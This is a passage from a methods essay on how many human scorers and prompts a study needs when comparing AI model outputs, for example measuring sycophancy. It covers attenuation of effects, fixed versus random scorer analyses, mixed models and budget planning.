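Random scoring errors do not systematically change the difference between two average scores. If the updated model really is 0.4 points more sycophantic, unreliable scorers will still find a difference of 0.4 points on average, though with more noise. But researchers often report a *standardised effect*, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Random errors increase the standard deviation, so they shrink the standardised effect. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive the relationship:

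observed standardised effect = true standardised effect × √reliability

Suppose the real scores within each version have a variance of 1. A difference of 0.4 points is then a true standardised effect of 0.40. If reliability is 0.5, the errors also have a variance of 1. The standard deviation of the observed scores is then √2 = 1.41, and the observed effect is 0.4/1.41 = 0.28.

The number of outputs a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the standardised effect, so a reliability of 0.5 doubles the number needed with perfectly reliable scores. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, using the usual 5% significance test and separate prompts for each version, a study needs about 196 outputs in total if the scores are perfectly reliable and about 392 if their reliability is 0.5. Averaging three such scorers raises the reliability to 0.75 and reduces the total to about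 261.

Conditions can therefore still be compared when reliability is low. Ellis calculates that a study of a large effect (0.80) would need 42 participants if measurement were perfect and 388 if reliability were 0.10. He concludes that any reliability above zero is high enough for a significance test if the researcher can add enough participants. This holds when scoring errors are independent across outputs, but adding outputs does not remove a scorer's consistent bias towards one of the models.

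Attenuation also makes standardised effects hard to compare between studies. If the true effect is 0.40 and r is 0.5, a team using a single scorer would typically report 0.28, while a team averaging five scorers would typically report 0.37 for the same two models. Both would find the same difference in scale points, which is a good reason to report that difference as well.

Researchers can correct a standardised effect by dividing it by the square root of the reliability. For example, an observed effect of 0.40 with a reliability of 0.25 becomes 0.80. The corrected effect is only as accurate as the reliability estimate, which is often uncertain when the panel is small. If the true reliability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the corrected value for an observed effect of 0.28 could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.51.

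*We need to talk about reliability* points out that attenuation shrinks observed effects only on average, and that measurement error also makes them vary more, particularly in small samples. A small study with unreliable scores can easily overestimate an effect by luck, so a researcher who finds a large effect in one should not assume that the true effect is even larger.

### Reliable scores and precise comparisons

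The Spearman-Brown formula describes the reliability of average scores, meaning how well they distinguish between outputs. A comparison between conditions can detect a difference even when that reliability is low. If every reply from the old model deserves a 2 and every reply from the updated one deserves a 3, reliability within each version is zero, yet the difference between the versions is easy to detect. Karvelis and Diaconescu describe the same pattern in psychology, where tasks that produce robust differences between conditions often distinguish poorly between individuals.

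A comparison of systems can also fail when reliability is high. Besides the three experts, five crowd workers scored the SummEval summaries, and Narayanan puts the reliability of their average at 0.83. But differences between the 16 AI systems that wrote the summaries explained only about 1% of the variance in the crowd workers' average scores, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, the figure was 18% to 34%. Differences between the news articles explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd workers' scores. Their average reliably distinguished between summaries but was useless for ranking the systems.

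Reliability is also a poor measure of whether scorers agree about the effect. In the invented study, the three scorers found differences of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 points between the two versions of the model. This disagreement accounts for only about 0.02 of the error variance of 0.6, because it shifts each score by at most 0.15 points. If all three had found a difference of 0.4, the reliability of their average would have been 0.81 instead of 0.80.

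## How few scorers can support an estimate of an effect?

The number of scorers a study needs depends mainly on how much the effect differs from one scorer to another. In the invented study, the three scorers found differences of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 points. The average effect of 0.4 is uncertain because three other scorers might have averaged 0.2 or 0.6.

### What makes an estimated effect vary

For each prompt, a scorer reads one reply from the updated model and one from the old model. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a difference, and 100 prompts and three scorers give 300 of them. Each difference is a sum of four terms:

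difference = true effect + prompt term + scorer term + residual error

The true effect is the average over all prompts and scorers of the kind used in the study. The prompt term, with standard deviation *a*, captures how the effect varies between prompts. For example, the update may change replies about a risky investment more than replies about a recipe. The scorer term, with standard deviation *b*, is the difference between the effect measured by one scorer and the average across scorers. This scorer-by-condition variation comes from habits such as Scorer 1's tendency to read exclamation marks as fawning. The residual error, with standard deviation *e*, is whatever remains for one scorer on one prompt.

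A scorer's leniency does not appear in the sum because it cancels when the researcher subtracts one of that scorer's scores from the other. The cancellation fails only near the ends of the scale where, for example, a lenient scorer cannot give more than a 5.

Averaging the 300 differences reduces the three kinds of error by different amounts. There are only N different prompt terms, and all the scorers share them, so their contribution to the variance is a²/N. There are only R scorer terms, and each one recurs on every prompt, so they contribute b²/R. The residual errors are all different and contribute e²/(NR). If the terms are independent,

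variance of the estimated effect = a²/N + b²/R + e²/(NR)

The square root of this variance is the standard error. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for ranking AI models that has the same three parts. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) derives equivalent formulas for psychology experiments in which people respond to words or faces under two conditions.

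Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8. If the errors in the two scores were independent, each with the earlier single-score variance of 0.6, the residual would have a standard deviation of 1.1. The residual can be smaller because a scorer who misunderstands a user's situation may misjudge both replies in the same way, and such mistakes also cancel out.

| Scorers | Prompts | a²/N | b²/R | e²/(NR) | Standard error |
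|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0400 | 0.0064 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0133 | 0.0021 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0040 | 0.0006 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0133 | 0.0002 | 0.12 |

With three scorers and 100 prompts, the scorer term makes up 70% of the variance. Using 1,000 prompts lowers the standard error only from 0.14 to 0.12, and no number of prompts can bring it below 0.2/√3, or about 0.115.

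Judd and colleagues note that many psychologists expect any study to be sensitive enough if it has enough participants, even if those participants all respond to the same few faces. They cite a review of one research area in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge. Studies of model outputs usually have the opposite imbalance, with hundreds of outputs and a handful of scorers.

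### When different scorers read different conditions

Suppose that three people read only the updated model's replies and three others read only the old model's. The study still produces 600 scores, but differences in leniency no longer cancel out. If leniency has a variance of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the average leniency of each trio has a variance of 0.2/3, and the difference between the trios has a variance of 0.13, seven times the total variance of the estimate in the crossed design. The standard error rises from 0.14 to about 0.38, and adding prompts would hardly reduce it. An effect of 0.4 could therefore easily come from one trio being more lenient than the other.

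This calculation assumes that the researcher assigns scorers to conditions at random. If the researcher recruits three scorers from the company for one condition and three from a crowd-work site for the other, any difference in how the two groups score biases the estimate.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) shows that scorers' leniency can hide real differences between dialogues. When the analysis ignored who gave each score, the reliability of single scores was zero for most qualities of a dialogue. Differences between the dialogues appeared once the analysis accounted for each scorer's leniency. If each scorer had read only one condition, no analysis could have separated leniency from the effect.

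A researcher may still want to stop scorers from seeing both replies to a prompt, perhaps because they would compare them instead of applying the rubric. Judd and colleagues describe a *counterbalanced* design for this purpose. Half of the scorers read the updated model's replies to the first 50 prompts and the old model's replies to the rest, and the other half do the reverse. Each scorer reads equally many replies from both versions, so their leniency cancels in the difference between their two averages. With four scorers, the standard error would be about 0.14, compared with 0.12 in a fully crossed design, but each scorer would read half as many replies.

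### Two analyses of the same scores

The crossed study can support two claims, and each needs its own standard error. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.4 and the variation in the data matches the assumed values of *a*, *b* and *e*.

If the claim covers only the three people on the panel, the scorers are *fixed*. The researcher can average their scores for each reply and run a paired t-test over the 100 prompts. The choice of scorers then adds no uncertainty, and b²/R drops out:

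standard error = √(0.0036 + 0.0021) = 0.076

The 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.55, above zero. If these three people scored many more prompts of the same kind, they would almost certainly still find more sycophancy, on average, in the updated model.

If the claim covers other people who might have done the scoring, the scorers are *random*, and the standard error is the full 0.138. The interval must also be wider because the researcher estimated *b* from only three people. A standard approximation gives about 3 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information supports the estimated standard error, so a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2. The interval is 0.4 ± 0.44, or −0.04 to 0.84, which includes zero.

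Each analysis is correct for its own claim, but the fixed analysis can't support a claim about scorers in general. Suppose the average scorer would see no difference between the two versions, but individuals lean one way or the other with a standard deviation of 0.2. Any three people will probably lean slightly in one direction on average. The fixed analysis would report a significant difference 28% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 prompts, it would do so 69% of the time, because the extra prompts make the estimate of those three people's leanings more precise.

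*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an imaginary pet-food company that records 56 meals to find out which of two recipes cats prefer. The same seven cats ate all 56 meals, which makes the evidence look weaker. By recording more meals, the company would learn more about those seven cats but little about other cats.

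#### How often does the choice matter?

Treating scorers as a random sample rather than as fixed can reverse a study's conclusion. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examined scores that three people gave to eight systems for generating emotional text in several languages. The differences between the systems were significant when scorers were treated as fixed (F = 18.62, p < 10⁻¹⁶) but not when they were treated as random (F = 0.59, p = 0.76). In pairwise comparisons, the fixed analysis found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs, and the random analysis found none.

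With only three scorers, an analysis that treats them as a random sample could easily miss real differences, so the lack of significant results is weak evidence. It is more telling that all three preferred the same system in only 5 of the 28 pairs, when they would have agreed on about 7 if each had ranked the systems at random. The fixed analysis, which covers only these three scorers, shows that they gave the systems different scores, but their averages give little idea of which systems other people would prefer.

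Scorers can also differ greatly in leniency and still agree about the effect. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) had people rate spoken translations between English and Nigerian languages from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same recording varied widely, but they consistently rated one type of system above the other, so *b* was probably small compared with the effect.

Including scorers in the analysis can also raise the number a study appears to need. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that track each scorer's behaviour across items with one that treats the scores for every item as a new sample. Tracking the scorers raised the p-values. In one set of comparisons, the best number of scores per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 for a dataset about toxicity. The increase for the toxicity dataset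 came from an analysis in which a different group of scorers handled each batch of items, so the scores in each batch reflected that group's habits.

#### A mixed model can leave out the important term

Researchers often analyse crossed scores with a *mixed model*, a regression that estimates the variation among scorers and prompts along with the effect. But a paper may report "random effects for scorers" when its model includes only a random intercept, which allows for differences in leniency. The model also needs a random slope to account for scorer-by-condition variation. Barr and colleagues found that models with only random intercepts can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives when the effect varies from person to person.

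In the R package lme4, the full model for the invented study is:

`score ~ condition + (condition | scorer) + (condition | prompt) + (1 | scorer:prompt)`

Replacing `(condition | scorer)` with `(1 | scorer)` removes *b* from the model. The result still looks like a random-scorer analysis, but its standard error for the effect is much too small.

In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three people blindly rated each attribute of the code and results that several AI models had produced. The paper checked the scorers' consistency using a statistical model with only random intercepts. The variance due to scorer leniency was 0.0014, compared with 2.80 for the remaining error, and the paper concludes that the scorers were highly consistent. These figures show only that no scorer was much more lenient than the others. Scorers with identical averages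 could still rank the AI models in opposite orders, and their disagreement would be included in the 2.80.

### Why two or three scorers reveal little about *b*

A random analysis needs an estimate of *b*, and the only direct evidence for it is the effect each scorer found. As with leniency, three values give only a rough estimate of how much people vary. If *b* is 0.2, the standard deviation of the effects three scorers find will be between 0.03 and 0.41 in 95% of panels.

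One panel might therefore find 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while another from the same population finds 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Both average 0.4, but in the invented study the first panel's interval would extend about 0.19 points either way and exclude zero, while the second's would extend about 0.65 points and include it. The chance selection of scorers affects both the estimate and how precise it appears.

If the researcher knew the standard error exactly, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors each way. A test that uses only the R scorers' effects has to estimate the standard error, so it uses a larger multiplier from the t distribution. The table lists these multipliers. The invented study's multiplier was 3.2 instead of 4.3 because part of its standard error comes from the prompts, and 100 prompts are enough to estimate that part well.

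| Scorers | t multiplier | Largest spread that is still significant | Probability that all lean the same way by chance | Distinct bootstrap resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 11% | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 40% | 25% | 10 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 63% | 12.5% | 35 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 81% | 6.3% | 126 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 95% | 3.1% | 462 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 140% | 0.2% | 92,378 |

The third column gives the largest standard deviation among the scorers' effects, as a percentage of their average, at which the average still differs significantly from zero. With three scorers and an average effect of 0.4, the standard deviation can be at most 0.16.

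Two scorers have to agree almost perfectly for their average effect to be significant. *What to do if N is two?* (Fries and Maris, 2021) discusses the same problem in brain research, where many studies use two monkeys. If a neuron's firing rate doubles in the first animal, the increase in the second must lie between about 85% and 115% for the average to be significant. By the same arithmetic, if one scorer finds an effect of 0.40, the other must find between 0.34 and 0.47. If the second scorer found 0.60, the result would not be significant, even though that effect is larger and in the same direction.

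#### Counting directions

A researcher can avoid estimating *b* by asking only whether each scorer found a positive or negative effect. If positive and negative effects are equally likely, the probability that all R scorers find an effect in the same direction is 2^(1 − R). For three scorers that is 25%, so their agreement is weak evidence about people in general. For five it is 6.25%, just above the usual 5% threshold, and for six it is 3.1%. A two-sided sign test therefore needs at least six scorers to reach significance, and if there are only six, they must all agree.

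#### Bootstraps and mixed models

A bootstrap cannot make up for a small panel. Resampling four scorers can produce only 35 distinct panels, however many times it is repeated. If three scorers estimated effects of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, every resampled average lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so a bootstrap over scorers alone gives an interval that excludes zero. The same would happen with any panel whose scorers all agree on the direction of the effect, and a quarter of three-person panels agree by chance.

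Mixed models can fail in a less obvious way, by estimating a variance as exactly zero. *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* (Chung, Gelman and colleagues, 2015) explains that standard methods often give degenerate estimates like this when there are few groups. In the invented study, about one in eight three-scorer panels would give an estimate of zero for *b*, although its true value is 0.2. A researcher who then drops the scorer term as unnecessary is back to the fixed analysis, perhaps without noticing.

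Small panels also limit what a study can detect. If *b* is 0.2 and the true effect is 0.4, a t-test over three scorers would detect the effect only 47% of the time, even with unlimited prompts. Five scorers would raise that to 91%.

### The argument over fixed and random scorers

The dispute began over words rather than scorers. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments in which people read, for example, a set of nouns and a set of verbs. Researchers tested whether a difference would hold for other readers, but not whether it would hold for other words. A few unusually difficult verbs could therefore make verbs in general seem harder than nouns. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". According to *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*, a volume of a Dutch journal, he said that "almost everyone" in language research had committed it.

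In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to experiments that use photographs or descriptions of people. They showed that ignoring the variation among these materials causes substantial bias, and proposed mixed models that treat both participants and materials as samples. In studies of model outputs, the scorers are usually the small sample whose variation is ignored.

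The main argument for random scorers is that readers rarely care about the particular people on a panel. They want to know whether the updated model is more sycophantic, and they expect a different panel to find roughly the same thing. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new materials because peculiarities of the old ones may have produced the original result. The same reasoning favours new scorers, since the original three would interpret exclamation marks the same way again.

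#### Limiting the claim instead

Fries and Maris accept the distinction, but they recommend a fixed analysis when a study has fewer than five animals, with a claim limited to those animals. They argue that journals should accept studies of a single monkey, because a second adds too little information about monkeys in general to justify using it.

One calculation estimates how common an effect must be in a population if every individual tested shows it significantly. Two such individuals support only the conclusion that at least 18% of the population would show the effect. With three, the figure is 34%, and it exceeds 50% only with five or more. The same would apply to scorers who each found a significant effect in the same direction, if they were a random sample, so three such scorers would show only that at least 34% of the population they were drawn from would find the effect.

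Fries and Maris also point out that some claims need only one case, and ask how many talking dogs a journal should require before publishing a report of one. One case is enough when it is unmistakable. For example, a single transcript in which a model helps a user hide a crime can establish that the model is capable of it. But a difference of 0.4 points on a sycophancy scale depends entirely on people's judgements, so a reader has more reason to ask who the scorers were.

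A fixed panel makes more sense when the scorers' own standard is what matters. If a company's policy team decides what counts as unacceptable flattery, a claim about that team's scores may be what the company needs. A claim limited to three graduate students who happened to be available is much less interesting, because they have no such authority.

#### Is the random analysis too cautious?

Clark's remedy was a statistic that combined the variation among people and words. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that it was very conservative when that variation was small. They also confirmed Clark's concern about tests that ignored one source of variation, which could produce ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases.

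Later methods have weakened the objection. Barr and colleagues found that mixed models with random slopes were not overly conservative, as the older statistic was, and lost little power even when the slopes did not vary. They studied samples of the size common in psycholinguistics, so their result may not apply to three scorers. In the invented study, though, the random analysis would also give only a slightly wider interval if *b* were really zero, typically about ±0.16 compared with ±0.15 for the fixed one. The wide interval found earlier comes mostly from real differences between scorers.

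Some researchers responded to Clark by running one test over people and another over words, and accepting a result if both were significant. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, showed that this practice still produces too many false positives, because neither test accounts for variation in both people and words. They also stressed that the right analysis depends on things such as whether the materials in the two conditions match. In the invented study they match because both versions answer the same 100 prompts. If each version had answered different prompts, differences in how much flattery the prompts invite would have added to the error, just as differences in leniency do when each condition has different scorers.

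A more basic objection is that scorers are almost never a random sample. They tend to be colleagues, students or whoever accepted a task on a crowd-work site. That is a good reason to describe the panel carefully and limit the claim to similar people, but it does not justify using the fixed analysis for a broader claim. Colleagues who share ideas about flattery will probably differ less than people in general, so even the random analysis may give too narrow an interval for the wider public.

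#### Borrowing information about *b*

The best remedy for a small panel may be to use evidence from outside the study. If earlier work had established that *b* was 0.2, the researcher would not need to estimate it from three people. The interval for the invented study would shrink from ±0.44 to ±0.27, and an effect of 0.4 would be clearly above zero. Even one earlier study with ten scorers, if it also gave an estimate of about 0.2 for *b*, would reduce the interval to about ±0.29.

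A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible beforehand. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, used data on coaching for the SAT, an American school test, to show why the prior matters when there are few groups. With eight schools, a prior that treated all values of the between-school standard deviation as equally plausible worked well. With only three schools, the same prior left a long tail of unrealistically large values. Gelman replaced it with a *half-Cauchy* prior, which falls off gradually above a chosen scale. He set the scale at 25 points, somewhat higher than he expected the true standard deviation to be. The new prior removed most of the unrealistic values without forcing the estimate towards zero.

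For a five-point sycophancy rubric, a researcher might choose a prior scale of 0.3 or 0.5, because scorers who read the same rubric are unlikely to differ by several points about the average effect. With only three scorers, the choice will influence the result, so the paper should state the scale and report results under others. Gelman also warns that the inverse-gamma prior, once a popular default, can concentrate the estimate near zero. For scorers, that would mean assuming much of the agreement that the study was meant to test.

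A value of *b* from one comparison applies only to similar comparisons. Scorers might agree closely when one model is plainly ruder than another, but disagree when an update adds exclamation marks. A value from the first comparison would then be too small for the second. Realistic values are hard to obtain because few papers report the effect each scorer found. Publishing those effects would take almost no effort and help later researchers choose a prior.

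### When one, three or six scorers are enough

One scorer can be enough when scorers would barely differ about the effect. If the rubric asks whether a spreadsheet contains the correct total, *b* should be close to zero, and the standard error with one scorer in the invented study would be 0.10. The experts in Singh and colleagues' benchmark agreed almost perfectly, which shows that such rubrics exist. However, *b* can't be estimated from one person's scores, so the evidence that it is small has to come from elsewhere.

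A single scorer may also be enough for a very large effect. If the updated model scored 2 points higher on a five-point scale, even a *b* of 0.6 would leave the effect more than three standard errors from zero. Ordinary differences between scorers would be unlikely to produce such a result, though a shared or systematic mistake still could.

Three scorers are enough for a claim about those three people, and often for a broader claim if good evidence about *b* already exists. Without that evidence, a broader claim requires the three to agree closely about the size of the effect, as the panel that found 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 did. If they find 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 instead, the researcher can report that all three found an effect in the same direction, and add scorers before claiming anything about people in general.

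Six scorers is a sensible minimum for a claim about scorers in general when the researcher knows little about *b*. Six is the smallest number for which unanimous agreement on the direction of the effect is statistically significant. With six scorers, a t-test can also give a significant result when the spread of effects across scorers is almost as large as the average effect. In the invented study, six scorers would give an interval of about ±0.24 around the effect of 0.4.

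Smaller effects require more scorers. Even with unlimited prompts, a t-test over scorers needs about ten of them for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only as large as *b*, and about 34 for an effect half that size. These figures assume that the scorers' leanings are independent, so six people from one laboratory who have discussed what flattery means may provide less information than six strangers.

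## Should a fixed budget buy more outputs or more scorers?

The best use of a fixed budget depends on the main source of error, which a small pilot can estimate. The money should go to more prompts if the effect varies mostly between prompts, and to more scorers if it varies mostly between scorers. The number of ratings per output is a separate choice, because thirty scorers can divide a set of outputs so that no two of them read the same one.

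### Planning a study from a pilot

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, offers a method for choosing the number of prompts and scorers. The researcher first runs a crossed pilot, called a *G-study*, to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from the models, the prompts, the scorers and their interactions. In a *D-study* (decision study), the researcher uses those estimates to predict the reliability of designs with different numbers of prompts and scorers, then picks the cheapest one that meets the target.

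Suppose the company now has five candidate versions of its chat model and wants to rank them by sycophancy. Every scorer will read every version's reply to every prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula for such a design:

relative error variance = (version-by-prompt variance)/N + (version-by-scorer variance)/R + (residual variance)/(N × R)

reliability = version variance / (version variance + relative error variance)

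The version variance measures how far apart the versions' true averages are. The version-by-prompt variance is large if some prompts bring out flattery in one version but not in another. The version-by-scorer variance is the same as the scorer-by-condition variation, except that there are five conditions instead of two.

A lenient scorer raises all five averages equally, so leniency counts as absolute error but not as relative error. Absolute error matters if the company wants to check a version's average against a fixed limit. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. One human scorer has a reliability of 0.69 when only relative error counts, and the example's variances imply 0.62 when leniency is included. For the average of three scorers, the figures are 0.87 and 0.83.

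#### A costed example

Each error component in this formula is half of the corresponding a², b² or e² in the earlier formula for the difference between two conditions, because that difference contains the errors of two versions. With the values from the invented study, the version-by-prompt variance is 0.18, the version-by-scorer variance is 0.02 and the residual variance is 0.32. Suppose the pilot also gives a version variance of 0.04, and the company wants a reliability of 0.80. Training a scorer costs $300, writing a prompt costs $5, and each score costs $1.

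| Scorers | Prompts needed | Scores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough | – | – |
| 3 | 86 | 1,290 | $2,620 |
| 4 | 52 | 1,040 | $2,500 |
| 5 | 41 | 1,025 | $2,730 |
| 6 | 35 | 1,050 | $3,025 |

Four scorers and 52 prompts are the cheapest combination. The cheapest number of scorers would rise to six, at a total of $1,225, if training cost nothing, and fall to three if training cost $1,000 per person.

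These answers depend on how accurate the pilot's estimates are. Even if other errors were negligible, a pilot with five versions and four scorers could only narrow the version-by-scorer variance to between about half and 2.7 times its estimate. If the true variance were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the cheapest design would have a reliability of 0.73. A cautious researcher would therefore plan for a value worse than the estimate, as the PainterBench team did when choosing its number of scorers.

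The version variance is also hard to estimate from a few versions, and whether a design meets the reliability target depends heavily on it. If the five versions were more alike, with a variance of 0.01, the same design would have a reliability of only 0.50, and reaching 0.80 would take at least nine scorers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore prefers to report the smallest detectable difference between two systems, 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance), which does not depend on how much the systems differ. In Anand's data, which came from AI judges, the uncertainty was about ±7% for the smallest detectable difference and more than 100% for the variance between systems. In the costed example, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.28 points, though a study would find a true difference of exactly that size significant only about half the time.

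#### What real pilots have found

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, where three people scored eight systems for emotional text, the scorers limited reliability more than the items did. Differences between scorers' averages accounted for 29% of the random variation in scores, and differences between items for 7%. According to the paper's calculations, a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 scorers with the existing 290 items, and three scorers could not reach it with any number of items. Even 27 may be too few, because the random-scorer analysis discussed earlier gives no clear sign of real differences between the systems for a larger panel to detect. Leaving out one scorer changed the top-ranked system in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first to last.

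*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the best use of a budget differs between benchmarks. When three AI judges decided whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, differences between the judges' averages made up 44% of the error variance in the overall safety score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of judges, about 80% of the error variance came from the choice of questions.

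Messing then projected the standard error of 360 designs for the safety benchmark. Using fewer replies and more judges reduced the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Keeping all the replies and using three judges and three wordings of the instructions reduced it by 49% but cost nine times as much. These figures apply to the average level of safety. In a comparison between models scored by the same judges, the judges' leniency would cancel out, so extra judges would help less.

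### The case for one rating per output

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested different ways of dividing scoring work in machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into scores. The data covered 181 documents, with 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, scored every system's translation of each document.

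The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling from these scores. They counted a ranking as stable if a repeat of the study put every significantly different pair of systems in the same order. For the same number of ratings, scoring each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than scoring half as many documents twice.

The variance formula for the invented study explains this result. Suppose R scorers divide the prompts evenly, K of them score each prompt, and whoever scores a prompt reads both versions' replies to it. Then

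variance of the estimated effect = a²/N + b²/R + e²/(N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, the total number of ratings, so the last term stays the same however the researcher divides the work. The middle term depends only on the number of scorers. Reducing K allows more prompts, which shrinks the first term. One rating per output is therefore best for comparing averages, provided that additional prompts use little of the budget.

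The table applies the formula to 600 scores, with *a*, *b* and *e* at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 as before.

| Scorers (R) | Prompts (N) | Ratings per reply (K) | Replies each scorer reads | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 200 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 50 | 6 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 300 | 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 300 | 1 | 50 | 0.08 |

With three scorers and a budget of 600 scores, rating 600 replies once each is barely better than rating 200 replies three times each. Dividing the 600 replies among twelve scorers, still with one rating per reply, helps much more.

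Riley and colleagues' result does not support using only one scorer, because their single ratings came from six or seven people. The simulated repeats drew on the same people, so the stability figures do not show whether a new group of scorers would produce the same ranking. The paper notes other limits: its scorers were experts, no translation had more than three ratings, and it considered only rankings, not absolute quality.

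#### Who should score what

Having the same person score all systems' translations of a document helped more. For German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations freely. Free assignment lets differences in scorers' leniency affect the comparison, and rescaling each person's scores to the same mean and spread recovered part of the stability lost.

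Riley and colleagues also recommend giving every scorer an equal share of the work, but their evidence is mixed. Equal shares made the German rankings more stable and the Chinese rankings less stable. They attribute this to an unusual pattern of agreement. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Pairs of Chinese scorers agreed less than pairs of German scorers on single documents (0.29 compared with 0.40), but the Chinese pairs agreed more over all the documents both had scored (0.85 compared with 0.69). Given enough documents, any one of the Chinese scorers would have produced nearly the same overall ranking.

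### The case for more than ten ratings per item

Two studies from a group at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology seem to recommend the opposite. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics. An item here is something people label, such as a social media comment that may be toxic.

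In their studies, people and models label the same comments, whereas in the invented study people score the models' replies. The better model is the one whose labels are closer to people's. The researchers simulated the labels using distributions fitted to real data on toxic and offensive comments. Model A's labels came from the same distribution as people's, and model B's from a slightly distorted one. The researchers wanted to find how many items, and how many labels per item, a test needs to detect that A is better.

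One metric was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean label for an item and people's mean label for it. With 1,000 items, a significant result on this metric required at least 25 ratings per item. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting up to 100 per item could be better than collecting fewer per item for more items.

Absolute distances need so many ratings per item because random errors do not cancel out in them. When two averages are compared, a score too high on one item can offset a score too low on another. An absolute distance counts both errors as positive, so noise makes both models look further from people than they are and hides the difference between them. More ratings per item reduce that noise. The share of items on which A is closer to people than B worked better as a metric with more items and fewer ratings per item. Homan and colleagues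 explain that small changes in an item's scores rarely change which model is closer.

#### When the majority is what matters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran similar simulations on data in which people choose a category. They tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result when noise made up 30% of model B's answers, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. The distribution metric compares the share of people who chose each category with the share of model answers in that category.

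| Data | Majority vote: ratings per item (budget) | Distribution: ratings per item (budget) | Items implied for the distribution metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) | 6 |
| Offensive content, 21 countries | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) | 7 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 1 (250) | 40 (250) | 6 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 100 (500) | 240 (250) | 1 |

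For majority-vote accuracy, one rating per item was best in three of the five datasets and two were best in a fourth. More ratings can make this metric worse because they can hide differences between models. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, while model A labels it toxic 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time. If one person's label is compared with one label from each model, A matches 58% of the time and B 54%. With several hundred labels from each, the majority is "toxic" for people and for both models, so both models count as correct and the difference disappears. The distribution metric still detects the gap between 70% and 60%, and does so more reliably as the number of labels grows.

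In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) write that reliable results often need more than ten ratings per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. The last column of the table is a reason for caution, because a budget of 1,000 with 120 ratings per item covers only about eight comments, and the last row describes a test with a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the same kind of noise degrades model B on every item. After a real update, a model may flatter users who ask about investments but not those who ask about recipes, and eight prompts would reveal little about such differences.

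The simulated models also give K answers per item, so raising K adds answers from the models as well as from people. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not test their recommendations by collecting new data. Their best K also depends on the statistical method. For the distribution metric, p-values were lowest with 40 to 240 ratings per item, but confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight.

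### When the same people rate many items

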